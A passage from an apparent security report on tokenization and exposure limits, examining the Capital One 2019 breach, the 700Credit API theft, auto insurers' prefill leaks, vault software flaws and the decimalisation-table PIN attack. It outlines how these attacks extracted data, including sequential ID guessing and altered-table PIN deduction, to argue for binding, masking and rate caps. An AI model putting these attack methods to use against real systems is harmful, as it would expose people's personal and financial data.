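HashiCorp's *Rate limit quotas* says the paid edition can count requests by identity instead of by address, so a thief gains nothing by using more addresses. Transform requires a paid licence or HashiCorp's hosted service, so its customers should have this option. Another setting puts all callers under one shared cap, which stays fixed however many identities a thief has stolen. However, one faulty or malicious program can use up the whole allowance and lock everyone else out. HashiCorp advises caution with shared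 caps, especially across a whole installation. If a shared cap applied only to the decoding path, a lockout would block reveals, but new cards could still come in.

HashiCorp presents these quotas mainly as protection against overload, and its sample figures suit that purpose but would leave the records exposed if an operator copied them. One example allows each identity 1,000 requests a second. If each request revealed one record, a thief with a single stolen identity could empty the 10-million-record vault in under three hours. Another example allows 500 requests a minute, or 120,000 in four hours.

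### Why operators raise the cap

A limit of five reveals a minute is enough for one support agent but too low for a busy office, where forty agents sharing a login could each reveal only one card every eight minutes. A shop that handles a few hundred refunds on a normal day may also face thousands after a product recall, and a cap near the daily average would force it to turn customers away. HashiCorp's optional blocking period makes a low cap more disruptive, because a caller that reaches the limit loses all access until the period ends.

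Batch jobs need higher rate limits than individual lookups. Suppose a company has to send a bank 600,000 card numbers each night in a two-hour window. The job needs about 83 records a second, so the administrator sets the cap at 100. If the cap applies all day, a thief who steals the job's login can take 1.44 million records in four hours. Skyflow sells pipelines for this kind of work, which take in a file of tokens and return it with the real data restored, so a per-minute limit on individual lookups does not suit them.

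Companies also have an incentive to set the limit too high, because a low limit draws complaints the same day and the harm from a high one doesn't appear until a theft. The sensible course is to give the nightly job its own login, restrict it to the records it sends, raise its limit only for the two-hour window, and keep the low limit for everyone else. Better still, the company can send the file through a proxy, so that the job never receives the numbers. Both arrangements take more work than raising the limit for everyone.

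### Flaws in the vault software

The arithmetic above holds only if the vault enforces its own rules. In August 2025 the security company Cyata disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in two widely used vaults, HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur. Both store passwords and keys for other programs, and Transform runs inside HashiCorp Vault. According to SecurityWeek, nine of the flaws were in HashiCorp Vault, which leaves five in Conjur.

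The flaws let an attacker bypass login checks, impersonate another user, gain extra privileges, steal an all-powerful administrator credential or run code on the vault's server, according to The Hacker News' *CyberArk and HashiCorp Flaws Enable Remote Vault Takeover Without Credentials* (2025) and other outlets. In Conjur, Cyata combined several flaws to take control of the server without logging in. Cyata also found flaws, some nearly a decade old, in the main login procedures of HashiCorp Vault's free and paid editions.

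Each kind of flaw defeats a different part of the bound. An attacker who poses as the refunds program gets its scope and cap, so the formula still holds, but one with administrator rights can rewrite both. An attacker who runs code on the server can bypass the policy check, the quota and the log, and is limited only by the machine's speed and the time until someone shuts it down. HashiCorp's default storage mode would still help a little, because recovering card numbers from the stored data requires the tokens. But the attacker could wait on the server and collect tokens as programs submitted them.

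Both vendors fixed the flaws. Cyata told CyberArk in late May, and CyberArk announced its patches on 15 July, about three weeks before the public disclosure. The Hacker News listed versions 13.5.1 and 13.6.1 as the repaired releases of CyberArk's self-hosted product, and Computer Weekly's *Black Hat USA* (2025) reported that all 14 flaws had been addressed. CyberArk said it knew of no attacks using them, which is only partly reassuring because an intruder who controlled the server could have tampered with the evidence. Cyata had just launched publicly as a seller of identity security for AI agents and stood to gain from the attention, but both vendors issued patches, which confirms that the flaws were real.

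In July 2026 HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-16* (2026) described another flaw, this one in the logging feature itself. A check meant to keep log files out of the folder for add-on programs did not always work when an administrator used an older setting. HashiCorp fixed it in version 2.0.1 and in updates to older versions. By 11 August the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) was warning of further vulnerabilities in every version of HashiCorp Vault before 2.0.3, so a company that had installed only the July fix was already out of date.

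### Rival designs and who sells them

Companies that sell other designs use this concentration as a selling point. In *Beyond payment tokenization*, Curran (2025) calls token vaults a single point of failure and writes that a breach of one "exposes everything". Shane Curran is the chief executive of Evervault, which holds the encryption keys while its customers keep the encrypted card data. Ubiq's *Vaulted vs Vaultless Tokenization* makes a similar case for the company's own "vaultless" products, which compute tokens with a key.

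Evervault's split helps against someone who copies a database, but much less against an intruder on the customer's own server, who has both the encrypted cards and the customer's standing right to send them to Evervault for use in payments. The number of cards at risk again depends on how many requests Evervault accepts before someone stops them.

Ubiq compares the two designs using unequal assumptions. It describes access to a vault as all-or-nothing and assumes that one interface can restore any value, but it rates the theft of a key in a vaultless system like its own as "limited exposure" because each key has a narrow scope. Basis Theory's containers and Skyflow's row filters can also limit vault callers to narrow scopes, and a vaultless system with one key for all its records would expose every record if that key were stolen. Ubiq's argument is stronger for a takeover of the vault's server,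 where the Cyata flaws show that narrow scopes may not hold.

Vault sellers also have a commercial interest. Skyflow makes the usual argument for keeping a single copy of the data but doesn't address how much a thief could get from that copy.

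## Capital One, 2019: decrypted data and unread tokens

In March 2019 an intruder copied files about some 106 million people from the US bank Capital One. The intruder had enough access to decrypt and read the files, but the bank had replaced most of the Social Security numbers (nine-digit numbers that US lenders and tax authorities use to identify people) with tokens, and those numbers stayed unreadable. The thieves in the previous section's calculations already held the right to turn tokens back into the original data. This intruder did not, so the incident gives some idea of how much data an organization can protect by keeping that right separate from permission to decrypt.

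### Three commands

The FBI agent on the case, Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, describes how the theft worked. Capital One kept the files in storage rented from a cloud company, Amazon Web Services. A misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers and run there. The intruder used three:

1. The first obtained security credentials for an account whose name ended in "WAF-Role". WAF usually stands for web application firewall.
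2. The second used that account to list the bank's storage folders, of which there were more than 700.
3. The third copied data from the folders that the account had permission to read.

The commands later turned up on GitHub, a code-sharing site, at an address containing the full name of Paige Thompson, a former employee of the cloud company. The FBI arrested Thompson in July 2019.

The account seems to have had little need for the permissions that the intruder exploited, including its standing access to customer data. Capital One told the FBI that the account did not normally list folders. In the bank's logs for 1 January to 20 July, the account opened one of the stolen files only on the day of the theft.

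When it announced the theft, Capital One (2019) said that it encrypts data as standard, but that the unauthorized access "also enabled the decrypting of data". It did not explain how. Cloud storage commonly decrypts a file automatically for any account allowed to read it, so the intruder may not have needed a key. Of the four ways to lose a vault's contents, this theft most resembles the use of valid credentials, although the intruder used them on a file store rather than a reveal interface.

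Capital One said that the tokenized data remained protected and that "the method and keys to unlock the tokenized fields are different" from those used for encryption.

Nobody at Capital One noticed the theft for almost four months. The copying began on 22 March, and on 17 July a stranger emailed the bank's address for reporting security flaws and pointed out the GitHub file. The bank tried the commands in the file and found that they still worked. Its logs had recorded the intruder listing folders several times on 22 March, so an alert for that unusual command could have exposed the break-in on the first day. The US senator Elizabeth Warren (2019) wrote to the bank's chief executive that the bank's internal controls appeared never to have detected the breach.

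### How many numbers were readable

Capital One announced on 29 July 2019 that the intruder had obtained about 140,000 Social Security numbers and about 80,000 linked bank account numbers. The account numbers belonged to customers with secured credit cards, which require a cash deposit. Martini's complaint, dated the same day, gives lower figures of about 120,000 and 77,000.

In January 2021, Capital One was still analysing the stolen files when it found another 4,678 people whose Social Security numbers were in them, according to its filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*. This brought the total number of affected customers to 198,419, which evidently covers people who lost either kind of number. The separate counts add up to about 224,700, so roughly 26,000 people probably lost both.

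Capital One also said that over 99 percent of Social Security numbers were not compromised. If the 140,000 compromised numbers were less than 1 percent of the total, the total was more than 14 million. The bank did not say whether it was counting only the numbers in the copied files, so 14 million is only a rough guide to how many numbers the tokens protected.

In Canada, the breach affected about 6 million people, and the intruder obtained about 1 million Social Insurance Numbers, the Canadian equivalent of Social Security numbers. That is about one number for every six people affected, compared with about one for every 700 in the United States. Capital One said in its announcement that it tokenized "select data fields", most notably Social Security numbers and account numbers, but did not mention Social Insurance Numbers in that passage.

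### Why some numbers had no token

There appears to be no authoritative public account of why Capital One had left these values untokenized. The letters it sent to customers in August 2019 come closest. One version of Capital One's *Notice of Data Breach* (2019) states that the intruder obtained the customer's Business Tax Identification Number, "which was your Social Security number". The owner of a small business may give a personal number where a form asks for the business's number. A system that tokenized the Social Security field but not the business field would then have stored that personal number without a token.

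Warren's letter draws this connection in a footnote that cites the magazine PCWorld. The customer letter does not, and it never mentions tokenization. According to the footnote, some numbers were neither tokenized nor encrypted, for example when small businesses entered a Social Security number in place of an employer number. This repeats a news report, and the single example leaves room for other causes. A second version of the customer letter states only that the intruder obtained a Social Security number and does not mention a business.

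The mix-up over business numbers also doesn't explain the 80,000 bank account numbers or the million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. The blogger Schoening gives a fuller explanation, saying that the bank's policy did not require tokens for an employee ID field that sometimes contained Social Security numbers, or for Canadian numbers, which have a slightly different format. This is plausible, but Schoening gives no source for it and also misdates the breach to August 2019.

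If Capital One had known every field that contained untokenized Social Security numbers, it could have included the 4,678 people found in 2021 in its 2019 count. The late discovery suggests that some of the numbers were in places where nobody expected them, although the bank has not said where it found them. Tokenizing chosen fields protects a number only if it is in one of those fields. An operator therefore also has to search the other fields, including free text, for values that look like the ones it means to protect.

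Regulators concentrated on other failings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's federal regulator, fined it $80 million in August 2020 for failing to assess risks effectively before moving major operations to the public cloud, and for being slow to correct the problems (OCC, 2020). According to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*, the regulator also faulted network security, controls against data loss, and internal audit.

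The forensic report by the security company Mandiant may contain a better answer. A court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it (DataBreaches.net, *Capital One to settle 2019 data breach class action lawsuit*, 2022).

### What separation saved

If the firewall account had also been able to call the tokenization service, the intruder could have submitted the tokens from the copied files. At 50 reveals a second, one of the rates in the previous section, revealing 14 million Social Security numbers would have taken a little over three days. A cap of five a minute would have slowed the intruder but still allowed about 842,000 reveals in the 117 days before the stranger's email. The account apparently had no right to reveal tokens, so the intruder took no numbers through the tokenization service, even though the bank was slow to notice and the intruder's credentials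 worked throughout.

This is the argument for separating the right to reverse tokens from the right to read the database. Many accounts need to read stored data for reports, backups and maintenance, and an intruder may take over any of them. If none of these accounts can reverse tokens, the intruder has to break into something else to get the real values. The separation also works even if nobody reads an alert in time.

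The evidence that the tokens protected the underlying data comes mostly from Capital One, which had an obvious interest in saying so. Even the FBI's description of the stolen data relies on the bank. Some support comes from the customers' lawyers, who had every reason to look for more victims. They reviewed more than 350,000 documents from Capital One and Amazon and hired Stuart Madnick of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study the causes of the breach. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2022) still puts the number of people with an exposed Social Security or linked account number at about 200,000. This support is only partly independent, since the bank itself identified the people covered by the settlement.

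The case is much weaker evidence that the tokenization service could have resisted an attack. The three commands in the complaint obtained credentials, listed folders and copied files. None of them called the tokenization service, and Capital One's announcement does not report any attempt to reverse a token. The intruder may not even have recognised the tokens, because, as Schoening points out, a nine-digit token can look like a real Social Security number. A more patient intruder might have looked for an account with detokenization rights, and public information about the incident does not show how hard that would have been.

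The encryption failed because access to the files included permission to decrypt them. Tokenization protected the Social Security numbers because the bank required a second permission to recover them. If Capital One had instead encrypted the numbers a second time, under a key that the firewall account could not use, they should have survived this theft equally well. Schoening is therefore mistaken to conclude that tokenization is safer than encryption.

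Tokenization also did not protect the fields the bank had left untokenized, so the intruder got readable names, addresses, dates of birth, incomes and credit scores. *Proper Tokenization and Encryption Would Have Saved Capital One* (2019), a critique from that August, accepts that encryption and tokenization had limited the breach but calls their use "more of a checkbox approach than a proper integration". Besides the fine, the bank agreed to pay $190 million to settle American customers' claims. According to Canada NewsWire's *Capital One 2019 Data Breach Class Action* (2026), it also agreed to pay $35 million to Canadians outside Quebec, subject to court approval.

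### A table or a key

The practical lesson depends partly on whether Capital One's system looked up each token in a table or used a key to compute the original number.

Capital One more likely used a key than a vault to recover the original values. In 2019 it described its tokens as "cryptographically generated" and referred to the "method and keys" that unlock them. *How Capital One uses tokenization to protect data* says that the company built a tokenization engine in 2018 and later developed a commercial product, Databolt, from it. Databolt is vaultless, and Capital One says in the product's FAQ that vaultless systems store neither tokens nor original values.

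One description, however, suggests that Capital One used a vault. In an interview sponsored by Capital One Software, the subsidiary's president, Ravi Raghu, told VentureBeat that a token maps back to an original kept in a digital vault. Raghu may have been describing tokenization in general. A Capital One executive told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the bank had for some time used format-preserving tokens, but systems with or without a vault can produce those. None of these accounts explicitly identifies the system that made the tokens in the stolen files, some of which held applications dating back to 2005.

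If the system did use a key, the lesson is that an account able to read tokenized files should not be able to obtain the key or call the service that uses it. Stealing the key would be worse than stealing a login, because a thief who also had the files could reverse the tokens on a private computer, without sending requests that the bank could limit or log. Changing the key would not protect files already copied, because the old key would still reverse their tokens. The bank would have to guard the old key for as long as a copy of those files might exist. According to Capital One, the government believes it has recovered the data and has found no evidence that the intruder shared it.

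Schoening recommends random tokens and a vault, which would leave no tokenization key to steal. But the vault's table would need the same separation, since a thief who copied it in readable form could also reverse every token offline.

The right to create tokens needs limits too. Capital One says that the same input always gives the same token, which lets analysts match records without seeing the real values. Someone who could tokenize all one billion possible nine-digit numbers under the right settings could list each number with its token, then look up every token in a stolen file without requesting detokenization. At Databolt's advertised top speed of 4 million tokens a second, tokenizing them all would take 250 seconds. The 2019 system may have been slower or had limits that prevented this, but restricting only detokenization would not stop such an attack.

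Databolt also shows that the separation need not be physical. Its engine runs in the customer's environment, next to the data, and access rules set from a central control system determine who may tokenize or detokenize what. Sensitive data therefore never has to leave the customer's systems, but the separation depends on those rules and on the protection of the keys. The engine keeps working if it loses its connection to the control system, so if an administrator withdrew someone's detokenization rights during an outage, the change would presumably not take effect until the connection returned.

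## 700Credit and the auto insurers: lookup services that answered attackers

The intruder at Capital One read the bank's files but never called the service that reverses its tokens. In two later cases, thieves sent requests to interfaces designed to return personal data. In October 2025 they took the records of about 5.8 million people from 700Credit, a Michigan company that supplies credit checks to car dealers. From 2020, others collected driver's licence numbers through the quoting systems of American car insurers. None of these systems was a card vault, but vault operators also have to decide who can request which data, and that is where the fault lay in both cases.

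### What a 700Credit partner could look up

Someone who wants a car loan gives the dealer a name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, and the dealer passes them to 700Credit. More than 200 other companies, including most of the big makers of dealer software, connect to 700Credit through APIs. One of these partners handled finance and accounting for small dealers without a finance office, according to American Banker's *How hackers stole vendor data on 6 million car buyers*. In CBT News' *Ken Hill on the 700Credit Data Breach and Dealer Impact*, 700Credit's managing director says the partner did not want to store consumers' details, so its software used a reference number for each person and fetched the details from 700Credit when needed.

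This kind of reference number works like a token. A thief can learn nothing from the number alone, the partner can keep it in place of the real data, and only 700Credit can exchange it for that data. The main difference is that a card token usually stands for one value, while each of these numbers stood for a person's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number together.

The partner was following the card industry's advice not to store data it didn't need. But 700Credit did not check that a reference number belonged to the account that submitted it. "We weren't validating the consumer reference IDs to the original requester," Hill told CBT News. As a result, the API returned data for any valid number, whichever account sent it, according to the trade newsletter Dealership Guy (2025). The partner's login therefore put at risk the customers of dealers it had never worked for, whereas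 storing its own customers' details would have put only those customers at risk.

Security engineers call this fault broken object-level authorization. The PCI Security Standards Council's four-step example of a detokenization request has the same gap.

### Ninety minutes in October

Thieves took over the partner's systems in July 2025. They found working credentials in its communication logs, along with details of how its software exchanged messages with 700Credit, American Banker reports. 700Credit encrypted the data on its servers and in transit, but the partner held a key for decrypting what it received, so the thieves could read the answers. The partner did not tell 700Credit about the break-in.

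On 25 October the thieves sent the API millions of requests, some with sequential reference numbers and others with random ones. 700Credit's security staff noticed and disabled the API after an hour and a half. The thieves kept attacking the company's other systems, unsuccessfully according to Hill. On 31 October they sent a message signaling that they had stopped.

The company's official notices give fewer details. In its notice to Nebraska's attorney general, 700Credit (2025) says it became aware of suspicious activity in its web application on or around 25 October, and that someone had copied records about dealers' customers. The settlement agreement attached to *Joint Declaration of Proposed Settlement Class Counsel* (Ostrow, Klinger and Miller, 2026) adds that the criminals used compromised credentials. Neither document mentions the missing check on reference numbers. That detail comes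 from Hill, and it is probably accurate because Hill had every reason not to volunteer it while customers were suing the company.

700Credit told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 5,836,521 people, according to SecurityWeek. The Michigan Attorney General's *Nessel Urges Consumers to Protect Their Personal Information Following 700Credit Data Breach* (2025) gives a total of nearly 6 million, including more than 160,000 people in Michigan. 700Credit's Nebraska notice lists 38,716 affected residents of that state.

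Hill said the thieves got about 20 percent of the company's data from May to October. Dealers collected the data during those months, but the theft itself was much shorter, though its exact length is less certain. American Banker reports that the mass requests lasted ninety minutes, but also that 700Credit dated the breach from 25 to 27 October in its Maine filing. If the thieves took everything in ninety minutes, they collected the details of about 1,080 people a second. Even over three full days, the average would have been more than 22 a second.

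If the 5.8 million people were a fifth of those on file for the period, the stolen login gave access to the records of about 29 million. At the pace of the first ninety minutes, the thieves would have needed six more hours to take the rest of the records.

In its notice to dealers, 700Credit says that its experts found no impact on its internal network and that all the activity was within one application, 700Dealer.com. This is consistent with Hill's account, because thieves who can get the data through an API don't need to break into the network behind it.

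### Why a quick alert was not enough

700Credit's alert worked well compared with the one at Capital One, where nobody noticed the theft for almost four months. The company still lost 5.8 million people's records because the thieves could take them so fast. At 1,080 records a second, keeping the loss to 10,000 people would have meant disabling the API within about nine seconds, and only an automatic limit works that quickly.

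A rate cap would have reduced the loss on 25 October. Under the exposure bound set out earlier, a cap of 50 records a second would have limited the theft to 270,000 records in ninety minutes, and a cap of five a minute would have limited it to 450. But the staff noticed the attack because it was so large, and a capped theft would have been harder to notice. The thieves had been in the partner's systems since July. At five records a minute, 100 days of unnoticed requests would have given them 720,000 records.

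Hill puts much of the blame on the partner's silence, telling CBT News that if 700Credit had known in July, it would have shut off the partner's access and avoided the breach. That is fair for this theft, but while the API had the flaw, a dishonest employee at any other partner with the same access, or a thief with that partner's login, could presumably have stolen data too. 700Credit could not count on every partner to discover its own break-in and report it promptly.

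### Binding a reference to the party that received it

The control that 700Credit lacked is called binding. The system records which party received each reference number and returns the data only to that party. One way to build it has four steps:

1. When an account first orders a credit check, the system issues a reference number and stores the account's identity beside the record.
2. When a lookup arrives, the system identifies the account from its login. It ignores any account name written in the request, because a thief could change that.
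3. The system compares this account with the stored one and returns the data if they match.
4. If they differ, the system refuses the request and logs the mismatch. The refusal is identical to the one for a number that does not exist, so the caller cannot learn which numbers are real.

With binding in place, the stolen login would have opened only the compromised partner's records. If 29 million people had been split equally among 200 partners, each would have had about 146,000, and a firm that served small dealers presumably had fewer. Losing those records would still have been a serious breach, but at most a few percent of the size of the actual one.

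Binding also makes misuse of a stolen login easier to detect, because a partner's software should almost never request another partner's records. An operator could automatically suspend an account after a few dozen mismatches. The thieves at 700Credit, who tried reference numbers in sequence, would probably have reached that limit within the first second.

The harder part is deciding who the rightful requester is. At 700Credit, the dealer collects the consumer's details, but a software supplier may fetch them. If the system bound each record to the supplier, a dealer that changed suppliers would lose access to its old files, and an administrator might then switch off the check. It would be better to bind the record to the dealer and keep a separate list of suppliers currently acting for that dealer. A supplier would then lose access when the dealer left, as long as someone kept the list up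 to date.

Random 128-bit reference numbers would have defeated the guessing at 700Credit on 25 October. If its reference numbers had eight digits, there would be 100 million combinations, and with 29 million in use, nearly one guess in three would find a real person. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a thief who tried a million a second would not expect to find one in use within the age of the universe. Random numbers can still leak, though, and software often writes reference numbers into its logs. Binding still works after a leak. Without it, a number copied from one partner's logs would work with any other partner's login. An operator should use both measures.

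### Who bore the cost

The missing check also burdened dealers who had no part in the mistake. A lawyer quoted by American Banker said dealers are generally responsible for notifying their customers even when a supplier caused the breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal reporting rule for dealers, let 700Credit file one notice for all of them. 700Credit started telling dealers on 21 November and planned to start writing to consumers on 22 December, 58 days after the theft.

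Ostrow and colleagues told the court that 700Credit had agreed to pay $17.5 million to settle the customers' lawsuits while denying any wrongdoing. That is about $3 per person before lawyers' fees of up to a third. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan provisionally approved the settlement on 4 June 2026 in its *Order Granting Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* and set the final hearing for 15 December.

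The company says it has no evidence of identity theft from the breach. Hill believes the data is contained, but concedes that this belief depends on assurances from the thieves.

### Quote forms that filled in the licence number

Car insurers had a different problem, because their public websites did not require a login. Many insurers' quote forms used a feature called prefill, which looked up missing details automatically to save customers typing. A visitor could enter as little as a name or address, and the form would add a driver's licence number, a vehicle identification number, a date of birth and more, according to The Record's *New York secures $14 million in fines from 8 car insurance companies*.

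The clearest description comes from the case of Root, an insurer that settled with New York's attorney general over a 2021 theft. As Thomas and Smith explain in *Auto Insurer Settles With New York AG Over Insurance Application Platform Security*, it worked like this:

1. A thief entered a real person's name and address, both publicly available.
2. Root's website drew that person's licence number from outside databases.
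3. The website produced a PDF of the application with the licence number already filled in.
4. The thief used a bot, an automated program, to repeat the process for other people.

New York investigators found that hackers used information from the insurers' forms to file false unemployment claims during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In effect, a name and address served as the token. They make a poor one because anyone can look them up and they can't be replaced after a leak. The exposure also reached far beyond an insurer's own customers, because the details could come from an outside database. Noblr, another insurer, did not sell its products in New York, but its quoting tool exposed the information of 80,000 New Yorkers, according to Brooklyn Daily Eagle's *NY Attorney General secures $500K against insurance company for data breach* (2024).

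Binding the data to its original requester would not have helped here, because the thief filled in the form and so was the original requester. The insurer needed proof that the visitor was the person named in the form, and a name and address do not prove that.

The simplest remedy was for the insurer's server to fetch the licence number, use it for the quote and return only the price. An insurer may need the number to look up a driving record and work out a price, but an honest applicant can read it off their own licence. Keeping the number on the server would have preserved the insurer's right to use it without giving every visitor a right to reveal it.

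### Masking that happened too late

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates insurers, warned companies about the thefts on 16 February 2021 and sent a second letter on 30 March after many more reports. The consulting firm Treliant describes the targets as public websites that "transmit or display redacted" personal information.

A website can send the full licence number to a visitor's browser and hide most of the digits only on the screen, so anyone who inspects the data the browser received can read the whole number. Noblr's tool exposed full licence numbers in several ways, including in its back end, and the attorney general alleged that GEICO similarly failed to protect numbers in the back end of its website. Masking protects a value only if the server removes the hidden digits before sending it, as Basis Theory's vault does.

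Even proper masking can make it harder for staff or customers to confirm that the form found the right person. Showing two or three digits of the licence number would usually let them check without giving a thief a usable number.

According to the DFS alert, quoted by Truță (2021) in *NY Department of Financial Services Issues Cyber Fraud Alert to Auto Insurers*, some insurers first noticed an unusually high number of quotes that visitors abandoned after seeing the price. This was a useful warning sign, because thieves had what they wanted by then and no reason to buy a policy. Comparing lookups with completed applications resembles comparing card reveals with refunds. The signal is imperfect because honest shoppers also abandon quotes, so an insurer has to know its usual abandonment rate.

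A rate cap is less effective on a public quote form than on 700Credit's API. The operator of an API can limit each partner's account, but visitors to a quote form have only IP addresses, and a bot can switch between many of them. If the cap applied to the whole form, a bot could use it up and shut out real customers.

### GEICO: one set of data behind several interfaces

The thefts from GEICO began in 2020. Hackers first obtained licence numbers from its public quoting tools, then exploited weaknesses in a separate tool for insurance agents, according to the law firm Hunton. The attacks affected about 116,000 New Yorkers, most of them through the agents' tool, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Fines GEICO $9.75M, Travelers $1.5M Over Auto Insurance Cyber Breaches* (2024).

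GEICO knew that thieves wanted licence numbers. The Record reports that criminals were discussing how to take them from the company, and that some bought policies and filed false claims to get them. GEICO then discovered that hackers had found a way to get the numbers through its API. It reported the incident to the attorney general's office in February 2021, but several New York regulators warned that its systems were still exposed.

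Fixing one form does not protect the data if another interface still returns it. GEICO needed to apply the same rule to every interface that could return licence numbers, including the agents' tool and the API. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's product guidelines, tokenization vendors should do the same. Removing the full number at the source would have protected all of GEICO's tools, including any that its security staff had forgotten.

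### Travelers: a password and seven months

In April 2021, two months after the DFS issued its public alert, hackers used independent agents' stolen credentials to enter Travelers' agent portal. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Insurance Companies Face $11.3 Million in Fines Due to Cybersecurity Failures* (2024) reports that the portal required a password but not multi-factor authentication. The hackers could generate reports that showed full licence numbers in plain text. The theft affected about 4,000 New Yorkers, and Travelers did not detect it for more than seven months, according to Hunton.

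If the hackers worked steadily for seven months, they took the details of about 19 New Yorkers a day. The true rate could have been higher, since people in other states may also have lost data, but it was far slower than the burst at 700Credit. A cap high enough for a busy insurance agency would probably have allowed it. A volume alert might also have missed it, especially if the hackers split the requests among several agents' logins.

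Binding would also have been difficult. Agents need to look up new customers to give them quotes, so limiting lookups to people they already served would have stopped their ordinary work. Travelers could still have applied that limit to existing policies.

Multi-factor authentication was the most obvious missing control, but it would not have stopped a dishonest agent or a thief who had taken over an agent's computer after login. Masking also covers those cases. An agent could have quoted a price without seeing the customer's full licence number, and reports with masked numbers would have been worth much less to anyone who stole them.

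### The penalties

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and the DFS announced the GEICO and Travelers penalties on 25 November 2024. James announced Noblr's penalty the following month, and both offices reached settlements with eight more insurers in October 2025.

| Announced | Insurer | People affected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | GEICO | about 116,000 | $9.75 million |
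| November 2024 | Travelers | about 4,000 | $1.55 million |
| December 2024 | Noblr | about 80,000 | $500,000 |
| October 2025 | Eight insurers together | more than 825,000 | $14.2 million or more than $19 million |

For 2025, The Record reports a total of $14.2 million and gives the figure of 825,000 people. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Superintendent Harris Secures More Than $19 Million From Auto Insurance Companies* (2025) reports more than $19 million for violations of the department's own cybersecurity regulation. However, the law firm Orrick's *New York secures over $19 million in settlements from auto insurers* (2025) describes the $19 million as the total for both offices. Adding the two totals could therefore count some money twice.

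Insurance Journal's *8 Auto Insurance Providers to Pay New York $19M Over Data Breaches* (2025) lists payments under the DFS settlements, including $3 million from Hartford, $2.775 million from Farmers, $2.25 million from Infinity and $1.85 million from Hagerty. Orrick notes that thieves in these cases used both public quote applications and agent portals, so the weaknesses at GEICO and Travelers were common in the industry.

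The penalties bear little relation to the number of people affected. Travelers paid about $388 for each New Yorker whose data the hackers reached, GEICO about $84 and Noblr about $6. An insurer therefore could not assume that a small theft would bring a small penalty, particularly if only a password protected a portal that displayed full licence numbers.

In March 2025, Attorney General James also sued National General, alleging that weak security had let hackers steal New Yorkers' data twice. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New York attorney general sues insurance companies over data breaches*, the suit seeks financial penalties and an order to prevent further violations.

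## Bank PIN modules: secrets worked out from permitted commands

700Credit and the car insurers lost data through interfaces built to return it. The hardware security module (HSM) that a bank uses to check PINs returns only yes or no to each guess a program submits. In 2003, two Cambridge researchers showed that a bank programmer could still use those answers to work out thousands of PINs in a lunch break. A vault has the same weakness if a caller with no right to reveal a value can deduce it using permitted commands.

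### How the module checks a PIN

Under a widely used IBM method, the HSM needs no list of PINs because it can recompute each one from the account number. Bond and Zieliński (2003), in *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking*, give an example:

1. The module encrypts the account number with a secret key and keeps the first four characters of the result, here 3F7C.
2. Those characters can include the letters A to F, which a cash machine's keypad lacks. A "decimalisation table" converts each character to a digit, so 3F7C becomes 3572.
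3. If the customer chooses a different PIN, the bank records the digit-by-digit difference, called the offset. With an offset of 4344, the customer's PIN is 7816.
4. When someone types a PIN, the module decrypts it, subtracts the offset, compares the result with 3572 and returns yes or no.

The key has to stay in the device because anyone who had it could compute PINs from account numbers and offsets. The PIN stays inside because banks bought HSMs to keep data confidential from their own programmers, which they could not trust their mainframes to do. Loading a new key normally takes several employees acting together, but checking a PIN is an everyday command that typically anyone with access to the host computer can run.

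### Changing the question

There are 10,000 four-digit PINs, so a programmer who tries them in turn needs about 5,000 attempts on average. The designers had allowed for that, but the program that requests a PIN check also supplies the decimalisation table, and many HSMs accepted any table.

With an altered table, the same command can reveal other facts, such as whether the PIN contains a 7. Of the 10,000 possible PINs, 6,561 contain no 7. Learning that the PIN contains a 7 therefore rules out 6,561 PINs, and learning that it doesn't rules out 3,439, whereas an ordinary wrong guess rules out one.

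Bond and Zieliński chose each check based on the earlier answers. They needed 15 checks on average and never more than 24. In one sample run, the first answer cut the candidates from 10,000 to 4,096, the ninth left 24, and the thirteenth left only the right PIN. The average could hardly be much lower, because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, and halving 10,000 down to one takes 13 or 14 checks.

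The attack worked on a real IBM 4758. Guesses have to reach the module encrypted, and an attacker may be unable to encrypt them. Bond and Zieliński addressed this with a version that reuses the encrypted PIN from a customer's own visit to a cash machine and takes 16.5 checks on average.

### Why a limit set for blind guessing fails

Banks had some reason to think that slow hardware protected them. Guessing one PIN blindly on a 1980s module took at least ten minutes at top speed, or about eight checks a second. By 2003, a typical module could handle perhaps 60 checks a second on top of its normal work, or 108,000 in half an hour.

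| | Blind guessing | Altered tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average checks per PIN | 5,000 | 15 |
| Time per PIN at the 1980s speed | 10 minutes | under 2 seconds |
| PINs in half an hour at 60 checks a second | about 22 | 7,200 |

Bond and Zieliński estimated that an attacker could find about 7,000 PINs in half an hour with their method, compared with 24 by brute force. With a withdrawal limit of £300 per card, this raises the possible theft from £7,200 to £2.1 million, although they thought one person could withdraw only £30,000 to £50,000 of it a day.

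To limit the attacker to one PIN every ten minutes again, the bank would have to allow only one check every 40 seconds, which would leave customers unable to use the cash machines. The vault rate limits discussed earlier are based on one request yielding one record. To calculate how many secrets a yes-or-no command could expose, the operator has to divide the number of permitted requests by the number needed to work out one secret. Better-chosen queries can reduce the number needed from 5,000 to 15 without any change in the rate limit.

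Alarms don't help much either, because fifteen checks are hard to spot among millions. A bank might count failed attempts on each account, but the count resets when the real customer enters the correct PIN, and an insider can time the extra checks around those resets.

### Commands that need only one or two calls

Berkman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *The Unbearable Lightness of PIN Cracking*, found other standard commands that revealed a PIN in one or two calls. One of them is "translate". A PIN typed at another bank's cash machine passes through intermediate computers called switches, and each switch uses this command to have its HSM decrypt the PIN and encrypt it again for the next stage. The command could also convert PINs from different accounts into a common form with only 10,000 possible encrypted values. An attacker could build a table of those values with about 20,000 preparatory calls,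 then look up each PIN that came through.

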